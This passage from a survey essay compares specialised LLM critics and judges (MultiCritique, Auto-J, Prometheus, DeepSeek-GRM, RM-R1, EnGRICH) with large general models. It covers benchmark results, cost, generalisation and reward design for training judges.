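The auditor was itself a model, and it may make some of the same mistakes as Astra because the same company developed both. The sample is also small. If it were a simple random sample, 42 out of 48 would be compatible with a true rate from about 75 to 94 per cent. For one of the four combinations of model and question set, the auditor confirmed only 6 of 11 repairs.

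The audit also measured only precision, and the conditions were favourable because every solution had a wrong answer and Astra's instructions included this fact. The audit therefore doesn't show how often Astra would report false errors in a correct solution, and nobody counted the errors Astra missed.

Li and colleagues also tested the repairs by having the original model continue its solution from the repaired step. In the 2,478 cases they could compare, the model reached the right answer about 10 per cent of the time with the repair and 6 per cent without it. The gain is small, but even after a good repair, the answer can still be wrong because of earlier errors or new ones the model makes afterwards.

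## Is a specialised critic still worth training beside a strong general model?

A developer who can use a large general model probably won't get better critiques by training a small critic. Large general models from 2024 wrote better critiques than MultiCritique's 7-billion-parameter critic, at least as GPT-4 rated them, and newer models are much stronger. The main reasons to train a small critic are now practical, such as cost and privacy.

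### Gains on larger and newer models

Lan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model about ten times the size of their critic, on their data. They report only limited gains and give no figures. They say this is because the model already beat GPT-4 on both CriticEval and CriticBench. GPT-4 wrote the final critiques in the dataset, so a better critic than GPT-4 has little to gain from imitating them.

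Two slightly older general models, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B, also did better on CriticEval than the finished 7B critic. Their scores had correlations of 0.75 and 0.73 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the critic. GPT-4 rated their critiques 7.83 and 7.05, compared with 6.07 for the critic's. On CriticBench, the three models were within about a point of one another.

The team also used SFT to train three other small models on the same data:

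| Model | Correlation with human scores, before and after | CriticBench F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.625 → 0.648 | 74.22% → 79.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.372 → 0.519 | 70.71% → 73.92% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.448 → 0.583 | 53.98% → 73.72% |

InternLM2.5 gained the most in F1, though stricter scoring may explain part of that. Llama 3's gain came from maths, where its F1 rose from 78 to 87 per cent; it got slightly worse on the other four kinds of question. Qwen2.5 improved on everything except code, but its correlation with human scores, already the highest, hardly changed.

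Before any critic training, Qwen2.5-7B was almost as good at scoring as MultiCritique's finished critic, which had an F1 of 75.66 per cent. The previous version, Qwen2-7B, had an F1 of only 45.66 per cent. Upgrading the general model therefore improved scoring more than training the new model as a critic did. A team that trains a critic may have to retrain it on each new generation of models to keep its lead.

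However, these results for newer models cover only scores and verdicts. The clearest advantage of MultiCritique's data was in the text of the critiques, and Lan and colleagues don't report how much that text improved in the three newer critics.

### How well trained judges generalise

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argue that small trained judges can't replace GPT-4 in general use. They tested Auto-J, Prometheus and two 7B judges, JudgeLM and PandaLM, whose main task is to compare two responses. They ran each judge on the test from its own developers and on the tests from the other three judges' developers. Prometheus compared responses by scoring each one separately.

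| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus scored higher than GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test but about 30 points lower on JudgeLM's and PandaLM's. Auto-J did much better on unfamiliar tests and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. Auto-J was trained on 58 scenarios and on both comparisons and single responses, so varied training may prevent some of the drop on unfamiliar tests.

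The trained judges did worst on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. On four sets of these pairs, they picked the right answer 17 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 77 per cent for GPT-4. Guessing would be right half the time, so these scores suggest that polish misled the judges. They were also less accurate than GPT-4 on conversations with several turns, at 49 to 55 per cent compared with 67 per cent.

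Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions, but this is too strong for Auto-J. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format when asked to reason before giving a verdict. Asking Auto-J to focus on factual errors in answers to questions changed its accuracy from 59.6 to 58.3 per cent, but a similar change to its prompt raised its accuracy on safety comparisons from 72 to 87 per cent.

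The team goes further and calls these judges task-specific classifiers, meaning they sort inputs into the categories they saw in training. To test this, the team trained three models on JudgeLM's data. One wrote its verdicts as text, another of the same size could only choose a category, and the third was a classifier about a twentieth of the size. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3 per cent. Their verdicts also agreed more often with one another than with GPT-4's.

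This is good evidence that a judge doesn't need to generate text to reproduce one dataset's verdicts. It is weaker evidence about critics, because a classifier can't write a critique and none of these experiments assessed the critiques. The study also didn't include MultiCritique's critic, which judged maths and code almost as well when its training data contained neither. This suggests that the critic learned something broader than the categories in its data.

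### What a small critic still offers

A small critic is cheap to run. MultiCritique's full procedure costs $0.29 in fees per response, or about $29,000 for 100,000 new responses, and the trained critic avoids these fees. The saving is smaller for a developer who would otherwise prompt a general model once per response, because a single call costs far less than the full procedure.

Huang and colleagues show how to combine a cheap judge with an expensive one. In their method, CascadedEval, the small judge evaluates everything and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half about which the judge is least confident. They measure the judge's uncertainty by the average entropy of its predictions,

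H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where T is the number of tokens in the judgement and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. If a judge splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69. The team then subtracts the entropy that the judge's starting model gives to the same text, to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge.

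Averaged over four tests, Auto-J alone scored 69.1 per cent, GPT-4 alone scored 78.9, and a combination that used confidence to choose which half of the cases to send to GPT-4 scored 77.2. Choosing that half at random should score about 74.0, so using confidence added roughly 3 points. The method halves the cost of using GPT-4 with little loss of accuracy, but it still needs a strong general model.

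Privacy and reproducibility are further reasons to use a local judge. Huang and colleagues point out that sending text to an outside provider can expose private data, and that results from a closed model are hard to reproduce. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so scores from different months can be compared. Researchers can also inspect its weights and read the full set of probabilities, which the entropy measure requires.

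But a developer gets the same benefits from a large general model with public weights, such as Qwen2.5-72B. The small critic is more practical because it needs less memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7B model take up about 14 gigabytes and those of a 72B model about 144, so the 7B model fits on one GPU while the 72B model usually needs several.

A machine-readable format is useful, but a prompted GPT-4 can produce it too. Training matters more for a small model, which may not follow a long format reliably from instructions alone. Small critics can also be useful alongside much larger models, as the critics for coding agents showed.

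A developer who trains a general model can add critique data to its training instead of building a separate critic. When Lan and colleagues did this, the model's general ability hardly changed, with ten of 18 benchmark scores rising and eight falling.

### Judges that learn to reason before scoring

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained judges with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final judgement. The judge writes its reasoning first, but nobody grades the reasoning. Many of these judges are called generative reward models because they produce text as well as a reward for training other models.

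In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a specialised critic called DeepSeek-GRM from a general model with 27 billion parameters. For each query, it writes its own criteria, called principles, then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. The training reward is 1 if the best response alone gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. If B is the best of three responses, scores of 6, 8 and 7 for A, B and C give a reward of 1, but scores of 6, 8 and 8 give −1 because B is only tied for first. For a single response, the reward is 1 only if the score matches the correct one exactly.

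DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 per cent on a group of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Sampling 32 evaluations of each item and adding up the scores raised its average to 71.0. Training another reward model to predict which evaluations were correct, and counting only the best 16, raised it to 72.8. Eight samples with the same kind of filter reached 72.0, but even eight evaluations per item use up much of a small judge's cost advantage.

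The principles helped, since the average fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. Ordinary instruction data mattered more. When Liu and colleagues left it out of the SFT stage, the average after that stage fell from 68.8 to 63.3. This supports Huang and colleagues' diagnosis that training only on judgements makes a model too narrow, and it suggests that including ordinary instruction data can help.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters to choose between two responses. Some judges first imitated about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models, while others started from models that had already learned to reason. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for choosing the response labelled as better and −1 for choosing the other.

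For maths, code and similar tasks, RM-R1 solves the problem itself before it evaluates the answers. For ordinary chat, it writes criteria with percentage weights, justifies them, and then compares the responses, quoting or summarising the relevant parts.

The best 32B version averaged 81.5 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for GPT-4o and 78.8 for the best ordinary reward model. The 7B versions, which are the size of MultiCritique's critic, averaged 73.9 and 69.2, below GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence of how a specialised critic would compare with today's strongest models.

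Training on reasoning seems to have helped. Chen and colleagues' 32B model, trained on about 9,000 examples, averaged 79.2 per cent when the examples included reasoning and 76.6 when they contained only the final answers. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, RMB, where accuracy rose from 66.9 to 72.0 per cent, compared with a rise from 88.8 to 89.0 on RewardBench. This variation between benchmarks may help explain why Auto-J's developers found no benefit from explanations on their own test.

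Rewarding a critic only for its verdict leaves its reasoning unchecked, as one of RM-R1's published successes shows. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40 per cent and picks the response labelled as better, partly because the other one lists vision loss, which RM-R1 calls atypical. This objection is doubtful at best, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight, but the judgement would still earn full reward because its verdict matches the label.

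### Reward models taught with human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to solve this by rewarding the critique as well as the verdict. They used 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 came with a human critique. A second model, MetaCritic, learns from those critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's quality is

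q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With two points covered correctly, one missing and one incorrect, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. The judge's reward is 1 + λq when it picks the right response, where λ sets the weight of the critique, so a lucky guess with a poor critique gets a smaller reward than a well-supported correct verdict. The reward is 0 for picking the wrong response and −1 for breaking the format.

If every attempt at a comparison picks the wrong response, the rewards give no training signal. MetaCritic's marks then serve as feedback for a second attempt, without revealing which response is better. Training uses the second attempt only if it picks the better response.

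On seven benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 4B model from 62.9 to 69.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning on format and verdicts alone raised it to 65.9. The critiques also became more reliable. With a 12B model, 17 per cent of correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26 per cent without q in the reward. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

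MetaCritic checks only the points on its list, so a critique could cover every point, add several invented flaws and still get a quality score q of 1. MultiCritique's penalties have the opposite weakness, since they apply to false flaws but not missed ones. Li and colleagues compare EnGRICH only with other reward models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how it would perform against a leading general model.

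None of these newer judges fully replaces MultiCritique's format:

| Judge | Training signal | Locations | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Best response ranked first, or correct score for a single response | No separate field | No |
| RM-R1 | Preferred response chosen | Quotations or summaries | No, only weights for criteria |
| EnGRICH | Preferred response chosen, plus coverage of key points | No separate field | No |

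RM-R1's quotations can partly replace sentence tags. The weights it gives to criteria can't replace severity labels, because a 40 per cent weight for accuracy doesn't distinguish a trivial factual slip from a dangerous one. RM-R1 and EnGRICH also need two responses to compare, so they don't suit someone who has a single draft to improve. A developer who wants a list of flaws with locations and severities would still have to prompt a general model or train on data like MultiCritique's.
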